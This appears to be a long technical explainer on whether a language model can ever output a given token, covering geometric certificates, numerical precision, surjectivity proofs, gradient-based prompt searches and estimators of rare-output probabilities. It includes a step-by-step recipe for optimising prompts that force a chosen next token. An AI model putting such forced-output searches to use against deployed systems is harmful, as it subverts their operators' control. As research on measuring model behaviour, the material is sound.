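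If there is no such direction, the region is bounded, and finding its farthest point from the origin can be difficult because a local maximum may not be the global one. Linear programmes can still find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. For D with a bias of 0.5, the first coordinate is between −0.42 and 0.30 and the second between −0.38 and 0.42. Every point in the region is therefore within 0.59 of the origin, so D never wins at length 1.41. In a real model, these limits may be too loose to rule the target out, and its status then remains undetermined unless the search finds a point in the region beyond the required length.

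When the tester has one point inside the sphere and one outside, solving a quadratic equation gives the point where the line between them crosses the sphere. For E at length 6, the line from (2.6, 3.9) to (6, 9) crosses at (3.33, 4.99), the hidden state given above. The final normalisation allows this point as a witness, although there may be no prompt that produces it.

Unused directions can remove the upper limit on length. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons" as regulating a model's confidence by writing to directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. If the toy model had a third coordinate that no token's vector used, the hidden state (0, 0, 1.73) would have the length that normalisation requires and would still give D the highest logit. The exact test accounts for this automatically, because D's region would extend forever in the third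 direction.

Real implementations also add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator in LayerNorm, which Jiang and Haghtalab leave out for simplicity. The constant makes $s$ slightly shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, or much shorter if the entries before normalisation were almost equal. A proof that covers every length up to $\sqrt{d}$ still holds. But to rule out a token like D, which wins only when the hidden state is short, the tester would have to show that the entries are never close enough to equal to make $s$ that short.

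### Certificates at a fixed length

The ordinary certificate requires a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors to equal the target's vector. At a fixed length, the average only has to come close, provided that the bias makes up the difference. The non-negative weights $\lambda_j$, which add up to one, prove that the target never wins if

$$\sqrt{d}\,\Big\|v_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j v_j\Big\| \;\le\; \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j c_j - c_t$$

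The left side is the most by which the target's logit can exceed the weighted average of the other tokens' logits before biases are added. The right side is the weighted average of the other tokens' biases minus the target's bias. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the target's logit never exceeds the weighted average of the others' logits, so it never exceeds the highest of them.

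The previous section gave a weighted average of A's and B's vectors that is 0.111 away from E's. At length 1.41, E can gain at most 0.16 from this difference, which is less than its bias disadvantage of 0.5, so the same weights prove that E cannot win. At length 6, E can gain 0.67, so the proof correctly fails. The gain equals the disadvantage at a length of about 4.5, the limit calculated earlier.

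This certificate covers all hidden states up to the given length, and convex duality guarantees that one exists whenever the target cannot win at any of those lengths. No such certificate exists for D with a bias of 0.5, because D wins when the hidden state is short. Proving that D cannot win at length 1.41 requires using the limits on the hidden state's coordinates instead.

### What is known about the GPT-2 tokens

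For the smallest GPT-2, the hidden states that Grivas and colleagues found are stronger evidence than the post's 11 verdicts, because anyone can check a hidden state by computing the logits. The two tests differed slightly, though, because Grivas and colleagues used the original output vectors and let the hidden state vary freely, while TransformerLens normally folds the scales into the vectors and centres them. Folding doesn't affect whether a vector lies inside the hull, but centring removes one of the 768 dimensions, which could in principle put a token's vector inside it.

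Each of the 11 tokens has a winning hidden state when the final normalisation is ignored, but their result doesn't show that every token can win at the length and with the shift that GPT-2's LayerNorm imposes. For GPT-2 XL, neither 4 nor 33 is a reliable count. Anyone repeating the test should also rebuild the list of candidates, because the post's own-direction test left out the bias too. With a bias, the tester has to scale the target's folded vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ before comparing the logits.

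### Ties and coarse logits

The tests so far assume exact arithmetic, but models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the size of the logit:

| Size of the logit | Gap in bfloat16 | Gap in half precision | Gap in 32-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 0.008 | 0.000001 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.000002 |
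| 32 to 64 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.000004 |

Suppose the target's exact logit is 20.02 and two rivals have 20.00 and 20.04. In bfloat16, all three become 20. Many decoders break ties in favour of the lowest token ID, so the target wins if its ID is the lowest. This can happen even if the target is exactly halfway between the two rivals and therefore unargmaxable. Conversely, a target at 20.05 beats a rival at 20.00 in exact arithmetic but ties with it in bfloat16, so the target may lose.

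Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits. The result can also depend on the hardware and on how many prompts the system processes at once, since both can change the order in which it adds the products.

Two tokens with identical vectors and biases always tie in exact arithmetic, so each has a trivial certificate that puts all the weight on the other. But the software may still output one of them. The tester should remove one token of the pair and test the other against the rest of the vocabulary. If that token can score highest, a decoder that breaks ties by choosing the lower ID can output the token with the lower ID but never the other. Reserved tokens and padding rows are the obvious places to look for such pairs, especially if the developers gave them all the same starting vector.

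A proof that covers rounding has to show that the target's logit is always below the highest logit by more than the rounding error. One way to do this is to move the target's vector a distance $\rho$ along each coordinate axis, in both directions, and check that each moved copy has an ordinary certificate with the target's original bias. For LayerNorm, the tester also has to centre the copies.

The copies help because at least one entry of $s$ has an absolute value of at least 1. If all $d$ entries were smaller than 1 in absolute value, their squares could not add up to $d$. One of the two copies moved along that coordinate therefore has a logit at least $\rho$ higher than the target's. Some other token always has a logit at least as high as this copy's, so the target's logit is at least $\rho$ below that token's.

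For D without a bias, $\rho$ can be as large as 1.18. At length 1.41, D therefore always trails by at least 1.18, so smaller rounding errors cannot make it win or tie. The method needs two linear programmes per dimension, or 1,536 for the smallest GPT-2, so it is practical for only a few tokens.

### Rechecking in higher precision

A stricter solver setting reduces numerical errors but doesn't remove them. In HiGHS, users can lower the tolerance for violated constraints from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-10}$, but no further (*List of options*). The tester should therefore check the solver's output separately.

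To check a witness, the tester applies the scale and shift to $s$ and recomputes every logit from the original weights in 64-bit precision. The target's lead must exceed the possible rounding error. If the absolute values of the 768 products in a dot product sum to 100, that error is at most about 0.005 in 32-bit arithmetic and about $10^{-11}$ in 64-bit. Typical errors are much smaller, but a lead of $10^{-7}$ in a 32-bit calculation is still too small to prove that the target has the highest logit.

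Checking a certificate starts from the model's stored weights, which are exact binary fractions even in a low-precision format. The product of a 32-bit weight and a 32-bit scale has at most 48 significant binary digits, and a 64-bit number holds 53, so multiplying them in 64-bit arithmetic adds no rounding error. If a deployed model uses weights rounded to 8 bits, the tester has to use those rounded weights, because rounding changes the vectors.

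The solver's weights usually reproduce the target's vector with a small error. If each of 768 coordinates is off by $10^{-7}$, the certificate still allows the target a lead of up to 0.00008 when the hidden vector has length 27.7. The inequality for certificates at a fixed length still rules out the target if the weighted average of the other tokens' biases exceeds the target's bias by more than this amount.

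Without such an advantage, the tester can take the tokens with positive weight and solve for their weights again using exact fractions. If the new weights pass the previous section's four-step check with no tolerance, the certificate is valid.

A high-precision check shows which tokens the weights allow in exact arithmetic. For a claim about a particular piece of software, the tester should also feed the hidden state into that software's output layer, in its usual number format, and see which token ID it returns.

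## From possible hidden states to real prompts

A winning hidden state makes a token speakable only if some prompt leads the network to compute it.

To see how prompts can miss it, we can give the five-token toy model a very simple network that averages the vectors of the tokens in the prompt. Token E wins when the hidden state points between 51.3 and 59.0 degrees:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Direction | Winner |
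|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 0.8) | 38.7° | A |
| E E E | (1, 0.8) | 38.7° | A |
| A B | (0.5, 1) | 63.4° | B |
| A B D | (0.4, 0.7) | 60.3° | B |
| A B E | (0.67, 0.93) | 54.5° | E |

A prompt that only repeats E never makes the model output E, however long the prompt is. None of the 30 prompts with one or two tokens makes it output E, and the only three-token prompts that do, out of 125, are the six orderings of A, B and E. If this model could read only two tokens at a time, it could never output E, even though some hidden states produce it.

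### A finite set of points

Each of GPT-2's roughly $10^{4814}$ full-length prompts leads to a single hidden state. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state. The proof covers models that start from random weights and are trained by gradient descent, and it assumes exact arithmetic. The paper also compares the final hidden states of 100,000 real prompts. The closest pair was 0.62 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 apart in Phi-4-mini.

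The hidden states of real prompts are therefore isolated points, and the region where a token wins could lie between them. Whether this is likely depends on how the points are spread. GPT-2 has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. However their hidden states were arranged, some direction would be about 60 degrees or more from all of them, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has so much room. But if the hidden states were spread evenly, about $10^{33}$ of them would still produce a token that wins in only one of every 100 trillion directions.

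So a shortage of prompts matters only for extremely small winning regions. The greater obstacle is that a trained network's hidden states aren't spread evenly. If Land and Bartolo are right that hidden states share a component that lowers the logits of under-trained tokens, nearly all prompts may produce hidden states outside the regions a tester wants to reach.

Knowing a winning hidden state doesn't reveal the prompt either. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states, but it needs the state at every position. Recovering the prompt efficiently from the last state alone is an open problem. A tester who found a witness by reflection has only that last state, and almost certainly no real prompt produces exactly that state.

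### The surjectivity theorem

A function is surjective if every point in its output space comes from some input. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that this holds for the blocks in most current language models, which normalise a vector, process it, and add the result to the original vector:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here LN is the normalisation and $f$ is any continuous function, such as an attention layer or a small feedforward network.

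Normalisation limits the length of the vectors it outputs, and a continuous function cannot turn vectors of limited length into arbitrarily long ones. So there is a number $M$ such that the block never moves a vector by more than $M$. Suppose the vectors have only one entry, $M$ is 3, and we want the output 10. The input 7 gives at most 10 and the input 13 gives at least 10, so by continuity some input from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10.

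In higher dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous function from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. For a desired output $y$, define

$$F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\|y\| + M$, so $F$ maps a ball of radius $\|y\| + M + 1$ into itself. Therefore $F$ has a fixed point $x^*$, where $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$. Rearranging gives $g(x^*) = y$, so $x^*$ is the input we wanted.

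The proof requires only that the normalisation is continuous and has bounded output, so it also covers RMSNorm. The small constant $\varepsilon$ in real implementations matters because without it LayerNorm is undefined when all the entries are equal.

The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so a stack of these blocks can produce any vector just before the final normalisation. Every hidden state that the final normalisation can output therefore comes from some sequence of input vectors. If a token passes the previous section's test at a fixed length, some input vectors make the model output it.

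A token that wins only when the hidden state is very short, such as D with a bias of 0.5, can still win for some input vectors, because the stack can produce a vector so close to zero that $\varepsilon$ keeps the normalised result short.

### "Almost always", and designs that are not surjective

Jiang and Haghtalab call a design *almost always surjective* if networks with that design can produce every output, except perhaps a set of outputs with zero volume. This must hold for all possible weights except a set with zero volume. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have no chance of landing in that set.

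The theorem for blocks with normalisation holds for any weights, so it doesn't need these exceptions. The exceptions matter for other designs, such as retention, a simplified kind of attention that works only if one of its weight matrices is invertible. A result that holds "almost always" may also not hold for a specific model, because computers store rounded weights, and the set of all rounded weights itself has zero volume. The same caveat applies to the proof that different prompts lead to different hidden states.

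Without the normalisation and the added copy of the input, the parts of a transformer can fail to be surjective:

- **Plain attention.** For some ranges of weights, a position pays exponentially less attention to itself as its input vector gets longer. With two positions, a short first output then puts a limit on the length of the second, so no input gives a short first output and a very long second one.
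- **Two-layer ReLU networks.** ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the weights leading to one output entry are positive, that entry can never fall below its bias. GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses, leads to a similar lower limit.

These results don't rule out any token for a GPT-style model, because adding the original vector back to each block's output removes both limits. The theorem doesn't cover models that, like the original 2017 transformer, normalise after each block instead of before it. For that design, Jiang and Haghtalab proved only a special case for a single block and left stacks of such blocks for future work.

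### Input vectors are not tokens

The theorem assumes that someone can choose the input vectors freely, but a user can only choose tokens.

Choosing the vectors freely makes a large difference. Jiang and Haghtalab's argument works even if all the earlier tokens are fixed and only the vector at the last position can vary. In the toy model, feeding in the single vector (2, 3) gives E the highest score, although no one-token prompt does. The vector that the theorem guarantees may also be much longer than any token's input vector, or far from all of them.

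The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the vectors, but gradient descent seems to find them easily. Jiang and Haghtalab chose 20 sentences from 2025 news articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 sequences of 2 to 50 random words. They optimised one input vector at a time, starting from zero and taking 200 steps, until the network's last layer gave the desired output. This succeeded for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token.

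If a token can have the highest logit at a hidden state that the final normalisation allows, the theorem already guarantees that some free input vectors will produce it. Finding those vectors therefore adds almost no evidence. The search is still useful as a starting point for finding input tokens and as a test of the optimiser.

### How to search for a prompt

Rumbelow and Watkins also searched for prompts by using gradient descent to adjust a prompt's input vectors so that a chosen completion became more probable. Most points between token vectors don't correspond to any token, so they added a penalty and a correction step that kept the adjusted vectors close to those of real tokens. They called the method reliable but gave no success rate.

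A tester can combine this approach with a search over actual tokens:

1. **Choose what to maximise.** The target's lead over its strongest rival is a better choice than its probability, since greedy decoding picks the target exactly when the lead is positive.
2. **Optimise free input vectors.** If this fails for a target with a permitted winning hidden state, the learning rate, starting point or number of steps is at fault.
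3. **Pull the vectors towards tokens.** Increase the penalty for distance from the nearest token, then replace each vector with that token's.
4. **Swap tokens.** Use gradients to suggest replacements at each position, run the model on a batch of the resulting prompts, and keep the best one.
5. **Run the prompt normally.** Feed in the token IDs without any adjusted vectors and check which ID greedy decoding picks.

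The lead often drops sharply in step 3, because a small change in the input can become a large one after many layers. Step 4 should therefore also start from random tokens and from the copying prompts that came closest to producing the target in earlier tests. These prompts may contain the target, as long as the model then generates it.

A search over token IDs can find a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce from text. Decoding the sequence to text and encoding it again, as done earlier for single tokens, reveals this. If the IDs change, the original sequence still proves that the model can output the token, but a user who can only type text may be unable to reproduce that sequence.

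For every search, the tester should record the prompt lengths, the number of restarts, the steps per restart and the number of candidate prompts. Without these figures, readers can't judge how thorough a failed search was.

### How often prompt searches succeed

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how often a short prompt can force a chosen next token. They took a passage from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and searched for up to ten tokens to place before the passage so that greedy decoding would continue it with the target. The passage's *reachable set* contains every token that a prompt can force in this way. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of passage-target pairs if at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the pairs have a prompt of at most $k$ tokens that forces the target.

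For prompts of up to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards: they tried every token in the vocabulary in front of the passage, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then repeated this for the token before it. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a token-swapping method like the one in step 4. In each of 34 rounds, GCG took the 128 most promising replacements at each position and tested 768 randomly chosen swaps.

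| Target | Model | Cases | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage's actual next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.2% |
| | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.6% |
| | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.4% |
| | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.5% |
| | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.7% |
| Any token, with equal chances | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to rare tokens, but it doesn't show that Falcon-7b cannot output half of its vocabulary. The search had to overcome a fixed passage, whereas a tester can use any prompt. The GCG stage also tested only about 104,000 prompts per target, while there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts. Because the search failed this often on mostly ordinary tokens, a single failed search is weak evidence that a model can never output a token.

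The successes are more informative because they show that a very low rank under ordinary prompts is not a good indication that an optimised prompt will fail. Some of the tokens that the model had ranked lowest after a passage came first after an optimised prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens that the search reached, the original rank was a poor predictor of how long the prompt had to be.

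Later work on controllability has mostly studied broader properties of the output. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) sampled requests for text with a certain formality, length or average word length, and estimated which values a model could reach. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole formality scale within five turns of dialogue, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the scale.

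Their method's statistical guarantee applies only to the distribution of prompts the tester chooses, and the method ignores outputs rarer than a chosen threshold. A token that only one prompt in $10^{20}$ produces would count as unreachable. That convention is sensible for judging whether users can control a model, but it cannot distinguish a token that is hard to produce from one that is impossible to produce.

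### Controls for a failed search

To interpret a failed search, the tester has to know how often the same search succeeds on tokens the model can output. These control tokens should resemble the target in how rare they are, how long their input and output vectors are, and how large a lead they can have over other tokens at a permitted hidden state. Common words are poor controls because nearly any search will find a prompt that makes the model output them.

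The tester can find suitable controls by running the model over a large body of text and noting which rare tokens ever get the highest logit. For each of these, the tester then knows a prompt that produces it, and withholds that prompt from the search. The target and the controls must get the same prompt lengths, restarts and steps. Searching longer for the target than for the controls would make the comparison meaningless.

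Suppose the search finds a prompt for 90% of the controls. It would then have a 10% chance of failing on a speakable target that is no harder to elicit than the controls, whereas it always fails on an unspeakable one. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the target is unspeakable by ten. Odds of 1 to 99 would become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. With a success rate of 46%, as in the last row of the table above, a failure would less than double the odds.

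The real evidence is weaker, partly because a small set of controls gives only a rough success rate. With 30 successes out of 30, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is above about 90%. The controls are also easier than the cases that matter most, because someone has already found a prompt for each control. A token that the model outputs for only a handful of the $10^{4814}$ prompts would almost never become a control.

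The possible results of the two searches support these conclusions:

| Free input vectors | Actual tokens | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Either result | Success | The token is speakable, and the prompt is a witness |
| Success | Failure | Undetermined, since the vectors may match no prompt |
| Failure | Failure | Undetermined, with evidence only as strong as the success rate on controls |

If both searches fail even though the target has a permitted winning hidden state, the surjectivity theorem shows that the first search missed a solution. The tester should improve the optimiser and repeat both searches before treating the failure as any evidence that the model cannot output the token.

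### Could a formal bound turn failure into proof?

For very short prompts, the tester can try every possibility. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and testing them all at 10,000 per second would take about 70 hours. If none produced the token, that would prove that no two-token prompt can. Testing every three-token prompt would take about 400 years.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) generalizes this limit. A verifier that can only run the model on inputs needs a number of queries that grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt length. Proofs are practical only for sets of prompts whose structure the verifier can exploit.

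A verifier that can read the weights can also calculate a region that is certain to contain the hidden state of every prompt, though it may be larger than necessary. If this region doesn't overlap the target's winning region, no prompt can produce the target, and the calculation is a certificate.

Jiang and Haghtalab give a simple bound of this kind. Each block moves a vector by a limited amount, so the whole stack moves it by at most some constant $C$. Before the final normalisation, the last vector is therefore within $C$ of the input vector for the last token and its position, whatever the earlier tokens are. If $C$ is larger than the length of that input vector, the bound allows the last vector to point in any direction, so it rules out nothing. This is likely in a deep model, because $C$ is the sum of the worst cases for every block.

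Bhargava and colleagues proved a different limit for a single attention layer. If a fixed passage pushes the layer's output too far from a desired vector, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it. The limit loosens as $k$ grows, and it doesn't apply when the whole prompt is free, because it depends on the fixed passage. It could be relevant to chat models, where fixed tokens follow the user's text. But it covers only one layer and one exact output vector, and Bhargava and colleagues call the case of several layers with nonlinear steps between them an open problem. *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 survey, still describes found prompts as giving a lower bound on what is reachable and theory as giving upper bounds for self-attention.

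The most detailed bounds track a whole set of input vectors through the network, layer by layer. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to check whether a model's attention patterns stay the same when its input vectors change slightly. They report end-to-end verification of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and know of no earlier result at that size. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, at about 45 minutes each. Searches for counterexamples suggested the true figure could be as high as 90.9%.

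These certificates cover changes of only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so each covers a single real prompt. The bounds across several layers also include an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling and then multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but showing that a token is unspeakable requires a strict proof, which this kind of estimate can't provide. In a small four-layer model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven bound, so using the proven bound instead would make the error term widen the region at least 75 times as much.

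Covering every prompt with such small neighbourhoods would take at least one certificate per prompt, and running the model on each prompt would be faster. Until someone finds a much tighter bound that covers all prompts at once, there is no practical way to prove that a token is unspeakable if it can win at a permitted hidden state.

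## Estimating how rare the token is when no prompt has been found

A tester who has found neither a prompt that produces the token nor a proof that none exists can still estimate how rarely the model outputs it. The estimate depends on how the tester chooses prompts.

### What a million failures show

Suppose the tester draws $n$ prompts independently from a fixed distribution, runs greedy decoding on each, and never sees the target. By the same calculation as for random hidden states, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a random prompt from that distribution producing the target is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can say with 95%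 confidence that the death rate is at most about 1%, but a patient could still die in the next operation.

After a million failures, the limit is three in a million, or 4.6 in a million at 99% confidence. At three in a million, a service that answers 100 million such prompts a day could still output the token 300 times. If the tester had drawn the million prompts uniformly at random from all of GPT-2's full-length prompts, about $3 \times 10^{4808}$ full-length prompts could still produce the token.

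The limit never reaches zero, because for any $n$, a token with a probability of $1/(100n)$ has a 99% chance of not appearing. At 10,000 prompts per second, reaching a limit of one in a billion takes about three and a half days, and one in a trillion takes almost ten years. *Missing data as data* points out that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. For a language model, that is possible only with very short prompts. Testing 99% of GPT-2's two-token prompts would still leave 25 million untested.

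The rule also requires independent prompts. Two hundred positions in one reply don't count as 200 prompts, because they all continue the same text. The rule doesn't apply to prompts the tester wrote by hand or changed after seeing the first results.

The limit holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled from. Testing a million Wikipedia passages gives little information about requests to copy a string, which are more likely to produce a rare token. The tester could instead draw half of the million prompts from Wikipedia and half from copying templates with randomly chosen examples. If none of the million prompts produced the token, the limit would be six in a million for each kind.

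### Searching for prompts and correcting for the search

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate probabilities that are too small for ordinary sampling. They assumed greedy decoding. Given a prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a target token $t$, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[z_t(x) > z_j(x) \ \text{ for every other token } j\right]$$

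where $z_j(x)$ is token $j$'s logit after the prompt $x$.

Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the target more likely, then corrects for the change. Suppose a prompt has five tokens, each of which is an exclamation mark with probability 1%, and the model outputs the target only when all five are exclamation marks. The true probability is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$. If the tester raises the chance of an exclamation mark to 50%, one prompt in 32 produces the target. Each success gets a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$, and dividing that by 32 gives the true probability of $10^{-10}$. In general, if $p(x)$ is a prompt's original probability and $q(x)$ is its new one, each success gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$.

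The difficulty is finding a distribution $q$ that produces the target often enough. Wu and Hilton's simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the token probabilities at each position separately:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

The score $s_i(x_i)$ is a gradient-based estimate of how much putting token $x_i$ at position $i$ raises the target's logit, averaged over prompts from $q$. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the method favours high-scoring tokens. Since the scores and $q$ depend on each other, the method updates both in rounds. It can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a model that outputs the target only when the last two tokens match.

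Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles such combinations by scoring the whole prompt:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{z_t(x)/T}$$

It reaches these prompts by a random walk. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new prompt by a rule that makes the long-run frequency of visits to each prompt proportional to $q$. The proposal method adapts greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping search described in the previous section.

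### Recombining parts of hidden states

Wu and Hilton's third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the target. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the hidden states.
2. Shift and rescale the hidden states so that they average zero and vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions.
3. Find the shortest vector in these new coordinates for which the target wins.
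4. Split each hidden state into the part along that vector and the remainder.
5. Combine every first part with every remainder, and calculate the share of combinations for which the target wins.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, which the method doesn't have to test individually. Because the target's winning region is convex, the first parts that make the target win lie in a single interval for each remainder. After sorting the first parts, the program can quickly count how many fall inside that interval.

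The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but removing the correlation between them doesn't guarantee that they are. Suppose a model's hidden state consists of two numbers and is always (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, −2), each equally likely. The model outputs the target when the first number is above 1 and the second is more than the first minus 1.5. None of the four hidden states meets both conditions, so no prompt produces the target. But QLD can combine the 2 from (2, 0) with the 2 from (0, 2). The model would output the target at (2, 2), so QLD estimates the target's probability as 1 in 16.

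Wu and Hilton also tried a simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. All three had 512-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight prompt distributions included hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words, Spanish words, shouted text in capitals, and phrases like "A for American". Prompts were 21 to 34 tokens long, and each distribution sampled every token independently.

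To obtain reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ prompts, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could make roughly 65,536 model calls per estimate. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would almost never find any of these tokens.

They scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss

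$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average losses were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
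| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. MHIS overtook ITGIS in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But the results varied by distribution. In the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the "A for American" pattern and 2.08 on hexadecimal strings.

Even the method with the best average loss is not very accurate. A method would get its loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 11 times too high, or nearly four times too low. The scores are also better than a tester could expect in practice. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula that replaced zeros with a small positive number. They fitted this formula to the reference probabilities, which a tester with a new token wouldn't have.

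QLD has a theoretical advantage when finding a prompt is hard. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is infeasible to find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. In their experiments, though, QLD remained worse than importance sampling even with many more samples, so its independence assumption caused some of the error.

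### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced QLD's recombination with a chain of easier estimates. Let $s$ be the target's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative when the target loses. For a rising series of thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

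Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) starts with 2,000 vectors recorded just before the final normalisation. It sets the first threshold so that about 40% of them pass, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy by up to 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. When the threshold reaches zero, the method multiplies the pass rates to estimate the probability. Twenty levels with a 40% pass rate give a probability of about one in 100 million.

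The random steps depend on a description of which vectors are typical. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve and treated the rescaled coordinates as independent. So GA-AMLS assumes independence, as QLD does, although it doesn't recombine parts of different vectors.

They used Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions, but scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. One version charges the same for estimates that are too high and too low by the same factor. The other charges nearly five times as much for an estimate that is ten times too low as for one that is ten times too high. Lower numbers are better:

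| Layers | Cost of errors | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | Equal | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | Equal | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | Underestimates cost more | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | Underestimates cost more | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | Underestimates cost more | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The two importance-sampling methods, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, did worst here. They often found no prompt for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero, and Parulekar and Liu did not replace the zeros. The exact size of the methods' losses depends on the penalty chosen for a zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

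GA-AMLS clearly performed best in two of the three models when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. QLD performed best in all three when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to estimate too high. Underestimates are the more serious error when claiming that a token is rare, which favours QLD. But QLD doesn't give a reliable upper limit either. When underestimates are penalized more, even a wild overestimate for these tokens gives a loss of only about 20, so QLD's average loss of 2,017 in the two-layer model must come from severe underestimates.

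The reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ is output only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD with equal compute. In the two- and four-layer models, QLD did better on tokens with at least 2,000 occurrences, while GA-AMLS did better on rarer ones.

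The choice of fitted distribution can also change an estimate greatly. In one check on hexadecimal prompts, fitting a normal distribution gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 of 12 tokens, compared with one of 12 for the default distribution. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD. Neither paper tested a model with more than four layers.

### What an estimate says about unspeakability

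Every target token in these experiments was speakable, since the model output each one at least five times across the 4.3 billion reference prompts. Every estimate of zero was therefore wrong. When an importance-sampling method returns zero for a suspicious token, the tester learns only that the search found no prompt.

A positive estimate from importance sampling is much more useful, because the method produces one only if the model outputs the target for some prompt. That prompt proves that the model can output the target, even if the estimate is inaccurate. The tester should save the prompt and rerun it.

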